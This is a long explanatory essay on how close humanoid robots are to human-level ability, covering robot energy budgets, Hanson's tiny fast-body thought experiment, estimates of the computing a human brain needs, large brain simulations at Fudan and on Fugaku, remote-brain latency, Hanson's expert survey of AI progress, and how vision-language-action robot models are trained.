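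Worldwide humanoid robot shipments totalled more than 38,000 in the first nine months of the year, according to Counterpoint figures reported in December by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力*, 2026). Counterpoint's associate director said that humanoids in factories and warehouses were still at the proof-of-concept stage. Theme parks, receptions and shops accounted for most of the growth in shipments.

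It is hard to tell from a demonstration how well a robot works. At the 2026 World Robot Conference in Beijing, humanoids sorted smartphones on a conveyor belt, but the exhibitor had chosen the phones, the lighting and the task. Another popular demonstration is folding clothes, which looks difficult. Gulf Today quotes Holson as saying that it requires only moderate precision, and adds that a mistake is unlikely to hurt anybody. Scientific American reported that most humanoids were still learning under remote operators or in simulators.

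Tests outside the laboratory are more informative, though each covers only some of what a body must do. Beijing's half marathon for humanoids in April 2026 tested legs, cooling and batteries. IDC judged it a clear advance on the previous year's race in *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026), but running does not test hands. Pharmacy work is a better test of handling, and robots from the Chinese company Galbot have moved from a pilot to daily operation in pharmacies. Shops change their stock often and stay open for long hours, which exposes faults that a short demonstration would miss.

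Buyers care more about the time between failures than about the best performance. In Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec recalled that customers for earlier mobile robots routinely rejected machines that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs. They would forgive a fault after six months. At 40 hours a week, six months is about 1,040 hours, so the whole BMW pilot was barely long enough to test one robot against that standard. It is also impossible to tell from the pilot's totals how often somebody had to step in.

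### An energy budget

A robot's working time is its battery capacity divided by its power draw. Suppose a humanoid carries a 10-kilogram battery that stores 200 watt-hours per kilogram, or 2,000 watt-hours. The power figures below are also assumptions. Liu and colleagues give a range from tens of watts to kilowatts for robots in general.

| Activity | Movement | Computing | Total | Working time |
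|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking continuously | 400 W | 100 W | 500 W | 4 hours |
| Standing and handling light objects | 150 W | 100 W | 250 W | 8 hours |
| Walking with a much larger computer | 400 W | 1,000 W | 1,400 W | 1.4 hours |

The first row agrees with the four hours that several makers claim. The last row matters for a copied brain, because a computer that used a kilowatt would drain the battery faster than the legs did. Hanson suggested keeping the brain in a fixed place and letting it operate a body remotely, so that the battery wouldn't have to power most of the computing.

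A person uses roughly 100 watts averaged over a day, so the same 2,000 watt-hours would last 20 hours. A person who is walking uses 300 to 450 watts, according to Riener and colleagues, and would use that much energy in about four and a half to seven hours, so the comparison with the daily average makes the robot look worse than it is.

People have a much larger advantage in energy storage. Petrol delivers about 20 times as much useful energy per kilogram as a good battery, even after engine losses, and body fat holds nearly as much energy per kilogram as petrol. A person can therefore walk for a full working day on stored fuel, while the robot would need 20 kilograms of batteries and extra power to carry them.

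In a factory this is only an inconvenience, since a robot that works for four hours and charges for two can still work 16 hours a day. Four hours could be too short far from a socket, for instance on a building site or in a disaster area.

### Hanson's seven-millimetre body

A copied brain could run faster than the original if its computer were fast enough, but an ordinary body would then feel much too slow. Hanson proposed smaller bodies to fix this in his 1994 essay. He calculated that a human-shaped body about 7 millimetres tall would move about 260 times as fast as a person's, and that a brain running at the matching speed would fit inside its head and use about 16 watts.

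The height is 1.8 metres divided by 260. The speed follows from a standard scaling argument. If every length shrinks by a factor of 260, the cross-section of a muscle shrinks by 260² and the mass it has to move by 260³. Force is proportional to cross-section, so the limb accelerates 260 times as fast. It also has only 1/260 of the distance to cover, so it completes its movement in 1/260 of the time. The tiny hand covers as many metres per second as a human hand but makes 260 gestures while a person makes one.

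To get the figure of 16 watts, Hanson also assumed that a brain model needs 10^15 instructions per second at normal speed, which becomes 2.6 × 10^17 for the fast version. He assumed it would run on nanomechanical computers, a design by the engineer Eric Drexler that calculates with moving parts of molecular size and that nobody has built. The processor and Hanson's 10^15 bits of memory would have to fit inside the skull, in a space of about 0.08 cubic millimetres.

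Heat is a serious difficulty. Hanson wrote that such people would glow like Tinkerbell in air, or might live underwater to keep cool. If the body's surface of about 27 square millimetres lost 16 watts by radiation alone, it would reach roughly 1,500 °C, close to the melting point of steel. Air would carry some of the heat away, but the body would still be far too hot for most materials. Hanson noted that larger and slower bodies could run much cooler.

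Such a body could not carry its own energy either, so it would need a constant supply from outside. It would weigh about 4 milligrams, and if all of that were battery of the kind assumed above, it would power the brain for less than a fifth of a second. At 260 times normal speed, this would feel like 47 seconds.

Hanson's calculation is sound for muscles but a much weaker guide to a body that anyone could build, because gravity does not scale with the body. To the tiny person, a dropped cup would seem to take about seven seconds to reach the floor instead of about half a second. Ordinary walking relies on the legs swinging like pendulums, and a pendulum 260 times shorter swings only about 16 times as fast. The tiny body could wave its arms at full speed, but it would need some way other than ordinary walking to travel at the same pace.

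### Whether the body was ever the obstacle

Moravec wrote in *Rise of the Robots* that humanlike robots were unattainable for lack of a brain, not a body, since industrial robots already had arms adequate for manual work. Good evidence supports him. Riener and colleagues found that artificial motors, joints and many sensors matched or outperformed their biological counterparts, while whole robots remained far less dexterous and versatile than people. This was true even of tethered robots, which don't have to carry their heavy power supplies, so batteries cannot be the whole explanation. The household chores completed by Physical Intelligence's robots also suggest that software was a limit, because better-trained controllers got more out of hardware without human-like hands.

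But an industrial arm is usually bolted to the floor, plugged into the mains and fenced off from people. A human-level robot has to work without a fixed base, mains power or a fence. Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres away from a full-size walking humanoid, because its motors put a lot of energy into keeping it upright, and if it falls, its legs can hit whatever is nearby. He calculates that doubling a robot's size multiplies the energy involved by at least eight. The energy of the fall itself increases 16-fold, because the robot has eight times the mass and falls from twice the height. The safety of standing beside a small humanoid is therefore poor evidence that it is safe to stand beside a large one.

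Remote control tests Moravec's claim more directly, because the operator supplies a human brain and any remaining failures come from the body or the connection to it. Holson, whom Brooks quotes, finds that operators get no good information about force at the robot's wrists and can do little with its fingers except open and close them. He guesses from videos that robots trained by remote control are precise to about 1 to 3 centimetres, which is enough to fold a towel but not to fasten a shirt button.

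## Processors: how much computing a human brain needs

Emulating how a brain works takes far more computing than matching what it does. A pocket calculator can multiply two numbers with a few thousand switches, but a computer that multiplied them by emulating a person would have to run billions of model neurons. Writing the robot's program directly, or basing it on how the brain is organised, requires only enough computing to match the brain's performance. Copying a specific brain requires enough to run all of its neurons and synapses, however inefficient that is.

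Researchers usually measure both amounts in operations per second, where an operation is one addition or multiplication. Moravec counted computer instructions, which are similar enough for estimates this rough.

### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Moravec started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did a similar job. The derivation, which Moravec (1998) gave in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, has three steps:

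- The retina reports on about a million small patches of the image and checks each one for an edge or a movement about ten times a second. This makes 10 million detections per second.
- An efficient vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes 10^9 instructions per second.
- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 10^14 instructions per second.

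Moravec's 2008 article in Scientific American compared weights instead. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing circuitry, and he rounded the resulting estimate to the same 10^14. For memory, he assumed one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) also checked his whole-brain estimate against chess. He wrote that the chips in Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the work of a general-purpose computer running 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of his estimate. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because nobody had measured that fraction. Phones have since played chess at grandmaster level with far less computing than Deep Blue, so the amount needed to match a human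 skill also depends on how good the software is.

### How the estimate became a date

Moravec argued that machines become more capable as fast as AI researchers get faster computers. He did not think supercomputers would produce human-like robots, because nobody would use a $20 million machine to do the work of one person. The robot's brain had to cost less than the person, which he took to mean about $1,000.

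In 2008, a home computer ran about 10^10 instructions per second, so it was 10,000 times too slow. Closing that gap takes a little over 13 doublings. Computing power for a given price had doubled every year in the 1990s, every 18 months in the 1980s and every two years before that. At those rates, closing the gap would take about 13, 20 or 27 years. Moravec allowed 20 to 30 years, which gives 2028 to 2038, and predicted a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities by 2040.

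Moravec had reached similar dates in earlier papers. *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994) placed human-scale robots between 2030 and 2040, with a somewhat lower requirement of 3 × 10^13 instructions per second. *Robots, After All* (Moravec, 2003) added an argument from evolution. Animals took about 200 million years to get from the first nervous systems to brains like a guppy's, and robots had made similar progress in about 20 years. At that pace, the remaining 350 million years of human ancestry would take robots about 35 years, until 2038. The argument assumes that whatever took evolution a long time will also take engineers a long time.

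If the brain needs ten times as much computing as Moravec estimated, the hardware arrives only three to seven years later, provided that prices keep falling at one of the rates above.

His hardware forecast has held up well. In 1998, he expected cheap machines to match the brain in the 2020s. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale in 2022 for about $1,600, performs roughly 8 × 10^13 operations per second on numbers with about seven significant digits. It reaches that speed only when it can do thousands of calculations at once, as it can for much of the work in vision and machine learning.

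The robots he expected from much weaker computers did not arrive on time. In 1994, he thought 10^9 instructions per second would be enough for a robot that could handle most everyday objects, and he expected such robots by 2010. In 2003, he thought a robot that could do almost any simple chore would need ten times as much computing and would arrive perhaps by 2020. In 2008, he doubled the requirement again but brought the date forward to 2010. Physical Intelligence's robots have far more computing than any of these figures, yet they succeeded in only about half of their attempts at household challenges. Fast hardware made such robots possible, but their software had to be developed separately.

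Hanson questioned the link between hardware and AI progress in an exchange with Moravec (Hanson and Moravec 1998). If progress depended on the power of the typical researcher's computer, he wrote, one could speed it up greatly by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. AI companies have since given their researchers far more computing than any laboratory had in 1998, and progress did speed up. This supports Moravec's view that computing matters a great deal, though most of the gains so far have been in software without a robot body.

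### Carlsmith's range

Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts for a newer estimate of how much computing would be enough to do what a brain does (Carlsmith 2020, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*). He compared this to planning a bridge by counting the bricks in an old one. The builder would learn how many bricks are enough, but a better design might need fewer.

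Carlsmith was sceptical of Moravec's starting point because the retina does more than detect edges and motion. It also anticipates movement, adapts to different lighting and signals when something expected fails to appear. Neural networks that predict the retina's output use roughly 10^13 to 10^14 operations per second, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling up from the retina to the brain is also uncertain. The brain has about 860 times as many neurons, but other comparisons, such as weight or energy use, give factors of up to a million. Multiplying by these factors gives 10^12 to 10^15 operations per second for the whole brain using Moravec's retina figure, and 10^16 to 10^20 using the neural networks. Carlsmith gave the higher range little weight because the networks may use far more computing than the retina's job requires.

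Carlsmith put most weight on adding up the brain's signals. He estimated that an average neuron fires only 0.1 to 1 times a second. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses in the brain, that makes a total of 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses every second, and he allowed 1 to 100 operations for each. He also allowed 100 to a million operations per second to calculate when each neuron fires. Together these give a range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. He thought the computing needed for learning would probably fit within this range, but he called learning a significant source of uncertainty.

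Physics limits how much computing a brain can do. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If each operation erases at least one bit, the brain can do at most about 7 × 10^21 operations per second.

Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that the chance of needing more than 10^21 is less than 10 percent. Moravec's 10^14 falls well within the range, though its derivation is shaky.

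These figures cover running a finished program. Machine learning also needs computing to create the program, because training means running it again and again. The Go program AlphaGo Zero, for example, trained on about 5 million games. A copied brain would come already trained, but its builders would still have to fit their neuron models to recordings. Zanichelli and colleagues could not find enough evidence for a general estimate of how much computing this would take.

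### Emulation at different levels of detail

In their 2008 roadmap for the Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much computing power it would take to run a human brain in real time at different levels of biological detail. The table lists most of these levels.

| Level of detail | What the computer keeps track of | Memory, terabytes | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
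| Groups of neurons | 10^8 groups, 10^13 connections | 50 | 10^15 |
| Spiking neurons | 10^11 neurons, 10^15 connections | 8,000 | 10^18 |
| Electrical activity within neurons | 10^15 compartments, 10 variables in each | 10,000 | 10^22 |
| Small molecules | 10^16 compartments, 100 substances in each | 10^6 | 10^25 |
| Proteins | 10^16 compartments, 1,000 substances in each | 10^7 | 10^26 |
| Location and state of protein complexes | 10^21 variables | 10^9 | 10^30 |
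| Individual molecules | 10^25 molecules | 3 × 10^14 | 10^43 |

The roadmap's figure of 10^18 operations per second for spiking neurons should probably be higher. It assumes 10^15 connections, 10 operations per update and 1,000 updates per second, which multiply to 10^19.

Simulating the electrical activity within neurons, rather than only their spikes, takes about the same memory but 10,000 times as much computing, because the model repeatedly recalculates the voltage in each of the thousands of compartments that make up a neuron. Most of the disagreement about how much computing emulation needs is therefore about biology, and experiments on real neurons will have to settle whether the simple models are enough. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues still described the hardware requirements as radically uncertain.

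### One calculation in full

For a simple estimate, suppose that the brain has 86 billion neurons with 5,000 synapses each, that each neuron fires once a second, and that the model performs 10 operations each time a spike reaches a synapse.

- 86 × 10^9 neurons × 5,000 synapses = 4.3 × 10^14 synapses
- 4.3 × 10^14 synapses × 1 spike per second = 4.3 × 10^14 arriving spikes per second
- 4.3 × 10^14 arriving spikes × 10 operations = 4.3 × 10^15 operations per second

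Simulating the neurons also takes some computing. The simplest common neuron model is the leaky integrate-and-fire model, which sums its inputs, loses charge over time and fires when it reaches a threshold. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it needs 4 to 40 operations per millisecond per neuron. For 86 billion neurons, this adds between 3 × 10^14 and 3 × 10^15 operations per second, so the total stays below 10^16.

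Storing the strength of every synapse at one byte each takes 430 terabytes of memory. The computer must also store which neuron each synapse leads to, and identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits, or nearly five bytes. At the eight bytes per connection that Sandberg and Bostrom assumed, the total is about 3,400 terabytes.

Changing the assumptions moves the answer a long way.

| Version of the model | Operations per second |
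|---|---|
| 1,000 synapses per neuron, 0.1 spikes per second, 1 operation per arriving spike | 9 × 10^12 |
| The calculation above | 4 × 10^15 |
| 10,000 synapses per neuron, 1 spike per second, 100 operations per arriving spike | 9 × 10^16 |
| As above with 5,000 synapses, but five detailed compartments in every neuron | 4 × 10^17 |
| As above with 5,000 synapses and simple neurons, but updating every synapse 10,000 times a second | 4 × 10^19 |

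The detailed compartments in the fourth row track the flow of charged atoms through the cell's membrane, which takes about 1,000 operations per millisecond for each compartment. The last row adds computing but no biological detail. Many simulators recalculate every synapse every tenth of a millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived, and this alone multiplies the computing required by 10,000. An event-driven program recalculates a synapse only when a spike arrives, but it saves less when neurons fire often, because keeping track of many events also takes computing.

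### The largest runs so far

The number of neurons in a simulation is a poor measure of how close it comes to a brain. In 2005, Eugene Izhikevich simulated 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses on 27 processors, according to the Future of Humanity Institute roadmap, but one second of activity took 50 days to compute. To save memory, his program regenerated the connections each time it needed them instead of storing them. This method cannot work for a copied brain, because the builders want to copy that brain's particular connections.

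Fudan University's human-scale model, published in a journal in 2024, did store its connections. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) first described it as a network of 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs). Computing one second of activity took 65 seconds when the neurons fired about 7 times a second, and 119 seconds when they fired about 30 times. Even the lower firing rate is well above Carlsmith's estimate for a real brain. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* reports that the model ran for about five minutes of biological time, which would take almost ten hours at the slower speed.

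The wiring came from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of one of the researchers. The scans divided his brain into small cubes, and a typical cube of cortex held about 834,000 model neurons. MRI roughly shows how strongly two cubes are connected, but not individual connections or even the direction in which signals travel. The team therefore connected the neurons at random, with probabilities taken from the scans.

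The model averaged about 600 synapses per neuron, while a human neuron may have as many as 10,000. Its neurons were leaky integrate-and-fire models, its signals crossed the brain without the delays found in a real brain, and its synapses could not learn. At rest, the simulated scan signals had a correlation of 0.93 with the real ones, but the team had tuned the model to match them. A visual task was a harder test because the team tuned only the region that receives visual input, and the average correlation across the brain fell to 0.53. The model is a large and useful simulation, but it lacks the wiring that would make it a copy of the researcher.

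A mouse model on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku had far fewer neurons but simulated each in much more detail, as a branching tree of compartments. The University of Electro-Communications (2025) reported almost 10 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions, covering the whole cortex but not the rest of the brain. Simulating one second of activity took about 32 seconds, according to *Simulation of How Brain Works*, a 2025 blog post. Tadashi Yamazaki, one of the project's leaders, told GEN that the run was a technical feat but only a first step.

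*CerebroSim* (2026), a September paper on a newer simulator, estimates that the Fugaku run performed 7.3 × 10^15 operations per second. If the run kept up that rate for the 32 seconds it needed to simulate one second of mouse activity, each simulated second took about 2.3 × 10^17 operations. A human brain has over 9,000 times as many neurons, so simulating one in real time at the same level of detail would take about 2 × 10^21 operations per second. That is about a fifth of Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of 10^22 for electrical activity within neurons. The lower figure is probably too low, because human neurons tend to be larger and have more synapses than mouse neurons.

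*CerebroSim* reports a simulation at the scale of 100 trillion synapses on the LineShine supercomputer. That is about twice the number in the Fudan model and close to the lower estimates for a human brain.

### Why memory and data links limit speed

According to Carlsmith, Fugaku can perform about 4 × 10^17 operations per second. The mouse simulation occupied more than 90 percent of the machine but used only about 2 percent of that capacity. The software may explain some of the loss, but ordinary computers are also poorly suited to running brain models.

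When a simulated spike reaches a synapse, the computer fetches several bytes from memory but does only a few operations with them. A modern GPU can do a hundred or more operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, so it spends most of its time waiting for memory. Neural networks in machine learning avoid much of this waiting because they use each number many times after fetching it.

The links between chips cause a second delay. A neuron's targets may be on many different chips, and every chip has to receive the latest spikes before it can start the next time step, so the whole simulation runs only as fast as the slowest chip. The Fudan team reduced this problem by placing strongly connected neurons on the same GPU, which cut the heaviest traffic between GPUs by up to about half. Even so, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) concluded from their tests in *Digital Twin Brain* that memory access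 and communication limited the simulation more than arithmetic did.

Faster processors will not solve this by themselves. Moravec's forecast covered only processing power, which Zanichelli and colleagues report has roughly tripled at its peak every two years. They report that memory speed has grown 1.6-fold over the same interval, and the speed of the links between chips 1.4-fold. Over 20 years, those rates multiply processing power by about 59,000, memory speed by about 110 and link speed by about 29.

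More realistic wiring would make the problem worse. The Fudan team estimated that ten times as many synapses would need about nine times as much hardware, or roughly 126,000 GPUs. Neuromorphic chips imitate networks of spiking neurons and keep memory next to the processing, which avoids some of the traffic. One of the largest neuromorphic computers, Intel's Hala Point, holds 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. About 75 of these machines would hold as many neurons as a human brain, but holding the 4.3 × 10^14 synapses in the calculation above would take more than 3,000.

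### On board or at a distance

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. If each GPU in the Fudan run drew 300 watts, a typical figure, the GPUs alone used about 4 megawatts, as much as 200,000 brains. They also needed at least 65 seconds to simulate each second of activity, so each simulated second took about 14 million times as much energy as a brain uses in a second.

A robot's on-board computer is much closer to a brain in power consumption. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, which went on sale in 2025 for use in humanoids, draws 40 to 130 watts. Nvidia rates it at about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, more than the 10^15 that Carlsmith thought would probably be enough. The rating is generous because it applies to very short, four-bit numbers, but it suggests that the speed of arithmetic no longer rules out running human-level software on board. The first two software paths could use such a chip if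 somebody found the right program. In 1998, Moravec expected large computers to train the software at the factory and modest processors to run it in each robot.

A copied brain would not fit in the memory of Jetson Thor, which has 128 gigabytes. The simplest version of the calculation above needs 430 terabytes, over 3,000 times as much. Power is also a problem. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, performs 1.74 × 10^18 operations per second on about 30 megawatts. At that efficiency, 4.3 × 10^15 operations per second would take 74 kilowatts, or nearly 4 megawatts if the program used only 2 percent of the machine's capacity, as the mouse run did. A model that needed 10^22 operations per second would take at least 170 gigawatts, the output of about 170 large nuclear reactors.

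With current hardware, an emulated brain would therefore have to stay in a data centre and control the robot over a network, much as Hanson suggested. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip takes 1 millisecond to a data centre 100 kilometres away, 10 at 1,000 kilometres and 100 at 10,000. A good mobile connection might add 10 to 20 milliseconds.

The human body has similar delays. A touch signal takes about 20 milliseconds to travel the metre or so from fingertip to brain, and the command back to the hand takes about as long. A robot's internal wiring has almost no delay, so a remote brain within 1,000 kilometres could respond about as quickly as a biological brain, as long as the model ran in real time. At 10,000 kilometres, the delay alone would exceed the 75 milliseconds a person takes to tighten a slipping grip.

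The robot would still need a local controller for its fastest reflexes and for lost connections, since it must keep its balance even when the remote brain is unreachable. It would also have to compress its camera images, because few mobile networks can reliably carry the 890 million bits per second of raw sensor data estimated earlier. Distance would matter even more if the copy ran faster than a person, because at 100 times normal speed a 25-millisecond delay would feel like 2.5 seconds.

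## The first path: writing the software directly

A chip small enough for a humanoid robot can now perform about as many operations per second as Carlsmith thought a brain might need, but the robot lacks a program. When Hanson compared the possible ways to get one, direct coding mostly meant people writing down, piece by piece, what the machine should know and do.

The builders of Cyc, the common-sense database, entered statements in a formal language, and a reasoning program combined them. Given the statements that glass breaks easily and that tumblers are glass, such a program can conclude that a dropped tumbler may break. Hanson wrote in IEEE Spectrum that by 2008 Cyc held millions of pieces of knowledge. He thought it possible, but unlikely soon, that Cyc would have enough knowledge to read and might then take in all written knowledge, learning faster as its knowledge grew. Language models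 have since learned from huge amounts of text, but without a hand-built store of facts.

Even a complete Cyc could not have washed a glass, because somebody would still have had to write rules for finding the glass. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels is 921,600 numbers. A rule for recognising a glass has to pick out the right combinations of those numbers, and most of the numbers change when someone moves the lamp. Chess is easier to program because its rules fit on a page or two and players can give reasons for their moves. Nobody can explain how they recognise a glass, so the programmer has no expert to ask. Hanson wrote in *When will computers be smarter than humans?* that minds feel simple to their owners but are far more complex than introspection reveals.

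Grasping is even harder to program when the object changes shape. A shirt can crumple in too many ways for a programmer to write a rule for each one. Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* explains that cloth has no fixed geometry and no single correct place to grip it, and that a slight slip of a finger can make it bunch up or fall.

### Hanson's survey

Hanson based his estimate that this path would take centuries on asking researchers he met, each with at least 20 years in a subfield of AI, how far it had come in that time. They answered with a share of the distance from the subfield's starting point to human-level ability. He began in 2012 with his own answer, as he explained in *AI Progress Estimate*. After returning to a conference on probability in AI, his old field, he guessed 5 to 10 percent, with no noticeable acceleration. A few veterans at the conference roughly agreed. He kept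 adding other people's answers until 2017.

If a field covers a fraction *f* of the distance in 20 years and keeps the same pace, the whole distance takes 20/*f* years, of which 20/*f* − 20 remain. An answer of 10 percent leaves 180 years, and an answer of 5 percent leaves 380. Hanson rounded this to two to four centuries in his talk *The Age of Em*. He gave the same range in IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017) for computers to match the brain's abilities if nobody managed to emulate a brain.

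AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* lists the answers. The last column below shows the formula's result for eight of them, counting from the year of each answer.

| Subfield | Respondent | Progress in 20 years | Pace | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | Steady | 380 |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | Steady | 180 |
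| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | No answer | 80 |
| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings, 2013 | Already past human level | No answer | 0 |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Under 1% | Faster | Over 1,980 |
| Language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% | Faster | 180 |
| Robotics | Jeff Legault, 2016 | 5% | Faster | 380 |
| Explanations people can understand | Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Under 0.5% | No answer | Over 3,980 |

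In AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, Asya Bergal repeated the calculation for the full set of answers and found a median of 372 years from 2020. Mitchell's answer implies the same figure, since eight of her 380 years had passed by then.

### Problems with the estimate

Hanson's sample was about 15 people he happened to meet at conferences, workshops and talks. Their answers imply waits ranging from zero to almost 4,000 years, so a few different respondents could have changed the result considerably. In *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, Grace (2015) tried to explain why researchers who named a date directly expected human-level AI in 30 or 40 years, when the answers about progress implied centuries. She suggested that Hanson might have reached people in slow subfields or researchers who were hard to impress.

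AI Impacts put a similar question to machine-learning researchers in 2016, without requiring 20 years of experience. It used 107 of the responses.

| Who answered | Number | Median years to human level, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years in the subfield | 69 | 24 |
| Everyone | 107 | 36 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 |
| Hanson's survey | About 15 | 372 |

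Experience accounts for part of the difference. Newcomers may overrate what they have seen, but they may also have seen faster progress. Suppose a field covers 5 percent of the distance in 15 years and another 10 percent in the next five. A veteran has seen it cover 15 percent in 20 years, and at that pace the rest would take another 113 years. A colleague who arrived five years ago has seen it cover 10 percent in five years, and at that pace the rest would take 43. They agree on the facts, and which forecast is better depends on whether the recent pace lasts.

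Hanson reported that researchers typically saw no acceleration. But of the nine recorded answers about pace, four, including those of both roboticists, were that progress had sped up, three that it was steady and two that it had slowed. In the 2016 survey, 67 percent of respondents reported acceleration. Whether progress accelerates matters more than any other assumption in the calculation. If a field covers 5 percent of the distance to human level in its first 20 years and then doubles its pace every 20 years, it covers 10 percent in the next 20 years, then 20, then 40. It reaches human level 86 years after it started, which is 66 years after the survey, instead of the 380 years after the survey it would take at a steady pace.

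In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson expected steady progress because citation patterns suggest that academic progress is not "lumpy" in any field. If no single paper matters far more than the rest, a sudden leap to human-level AI is unlikely. But citations measure how much other researchers use a paper, and many modest papers can still add up to rapid progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that AI had progressed faster over the previous 18 months than professional-standard forecasters, AI experts or the general public had expected.

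The method failed most clearly for language. Cardie's answer of 20 percent implied that human-level language processing would arrive in 2093, and Kautz's 10 percent implied a date near the end of the 22nd century. Within about a decade of both answers, language models could translate, summarise and answer questions well enough to do much of the work that researchers in 2013 had in mind.

The percentages are not measurements, because nobody has a unit for progress toward human-level reasoning. To limit one bias, Hanson asked respondents to judge each field as people had defined it 20 years earlier, so that they could not redefine it around its successes. This leaves out fields that did not yet exist.

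The extrapolation also treats AI as human-level once the median subfield reaches that level. A robot that does nearly all human work needs every essential skill, including grasping, for which Dollar's answer implies a wait of about 2,000 years. But one general method could advance many subfields at once. Korzekwa and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 AI researchers for dates directly, and the combined forecast was a 50 percent chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047.

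### Where machine learning fits

A neural network is a long calculation containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers. To train one to move a robot's wrist, engineers give it a camera image from a recording in which a person turned the wrist 10 degrees. If the network outputs 14 degrees, the training program calculates how each adjustable number contributed to the error and changes each one slightly to reduce it. After many examples, the network may also produce good outputs for images that were not in the recordings. The engineers never write a rule for turning the wrist, and they can't easily read one from the finished numbers.

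Hanson's *Can Human-Like Software Win?* separates software that people "write (or train)" from software that comes from human brains. But machine learning has something in common with all three software paths. Engineers still design the learning procedure, as in direct coding, and neural networks are loosely based on how brains are organised. Many of the training examples record what people did, so a skill can pass from a person to a machine without anyone understanding it, as it would in a copied brain. The result is still a simulation rather than an emulation, because the network matches only people's behaviour.

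Machine learning weakens Hanson's argument that writing the software would take centuries, because people no longer have to build the tools of intelligence one at a time. The same training procedure can work for quite different jobs. Figure used one network design for sorting packages and for folding laundry, and changed only the training data. Figure also replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code for walking and balance with a single network, according to RoboHorizon's *Figure's Helix 02 Ditches Code for a Brain* (2026).

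People still do much of the work, though they now supply examples more often than rules. AI companies pay doctors and other specialists to write questions and worked answers. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, quoted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, compared this spending with the expert systems of earlier decades, for which specialists' knowledge was written directly into code. Millidge took the need for such examples as a sign that AI still lacked a core ability to learn. If he is right, a robot may need new data for each trade it takes up, in which case part of Hanson's argument would still hold.

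### From camera image to motor command

The leading robot programs in 2026 are vision-language-action models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that engineers train them on sequences of images, language and robot actions. Designs vary, but a typical one would put a glass on a drying rack in these steps:

1. The cameras photograph the sink, and the joint sensors report where the robot's limbs are.
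2. Software shrinks each image to 224 by 224 pixels and cuts it into 196 square patches. It converts each patch into a list of numbers.
3. The software breaks the instruction "put the glass on the rack" into words or parts of words and converts those into lists of numbers too.
4. A large neural network combines all the lists. Because it has usually trained on captioned images already, it can connect the word "glass" with the patches that show one.
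5. The final part of the network calculates target positions for the joints over the next half second to two seconds.
6. A controller in each joint adjusts the motor current until the joint reaches its target. The cameras then take new images and the cycle starts again.

Step 5 can work in two ways. In the older method, engineers divide each joint's range into, say, 256 small intervals, and the network picks one interval at a time, as a language model produces one piece of a word at a time. A simple arm with seven values to set needs seven choices for each moment of movement. A humanoid with 40 joints that sets new targets 50 times a second needs 2,000 choices per second. Figure's *Helix* instead calculates positions directly as continuous values, which the company chose because the older method scales badly to humanoids.

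Later versions give the network more information. In Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, one network takes in images from cameras in the head and palms, touch readings from the fingertips, and the position of the whole body. It then sets targets for every joint from the legs to the fingers. A faster, lower-level network keeps the robot balanced as the joints move to those targets.

The value of machine learning here depends on whether the robot can cope with something new. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the example of a robot that has learned to pick up red pencils and then has to pick up blue ones. If engineers must collect new examples and train it again, machine learning has saved them little work compared with writing rules. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) calls coping with new situations the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility and dexterity, because every home has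 different objects in different places.

### Where the training data come from

Language models could learn from the internet, but there was no comparable store of recorded movement for robots, so companies have had to make one. The most direct method is to have people operate robots by remote control and record the images and joint movements together. The training program behind *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) used more than 100,000 hours of real-world recordings, about as many hours as one person works in 53 years.

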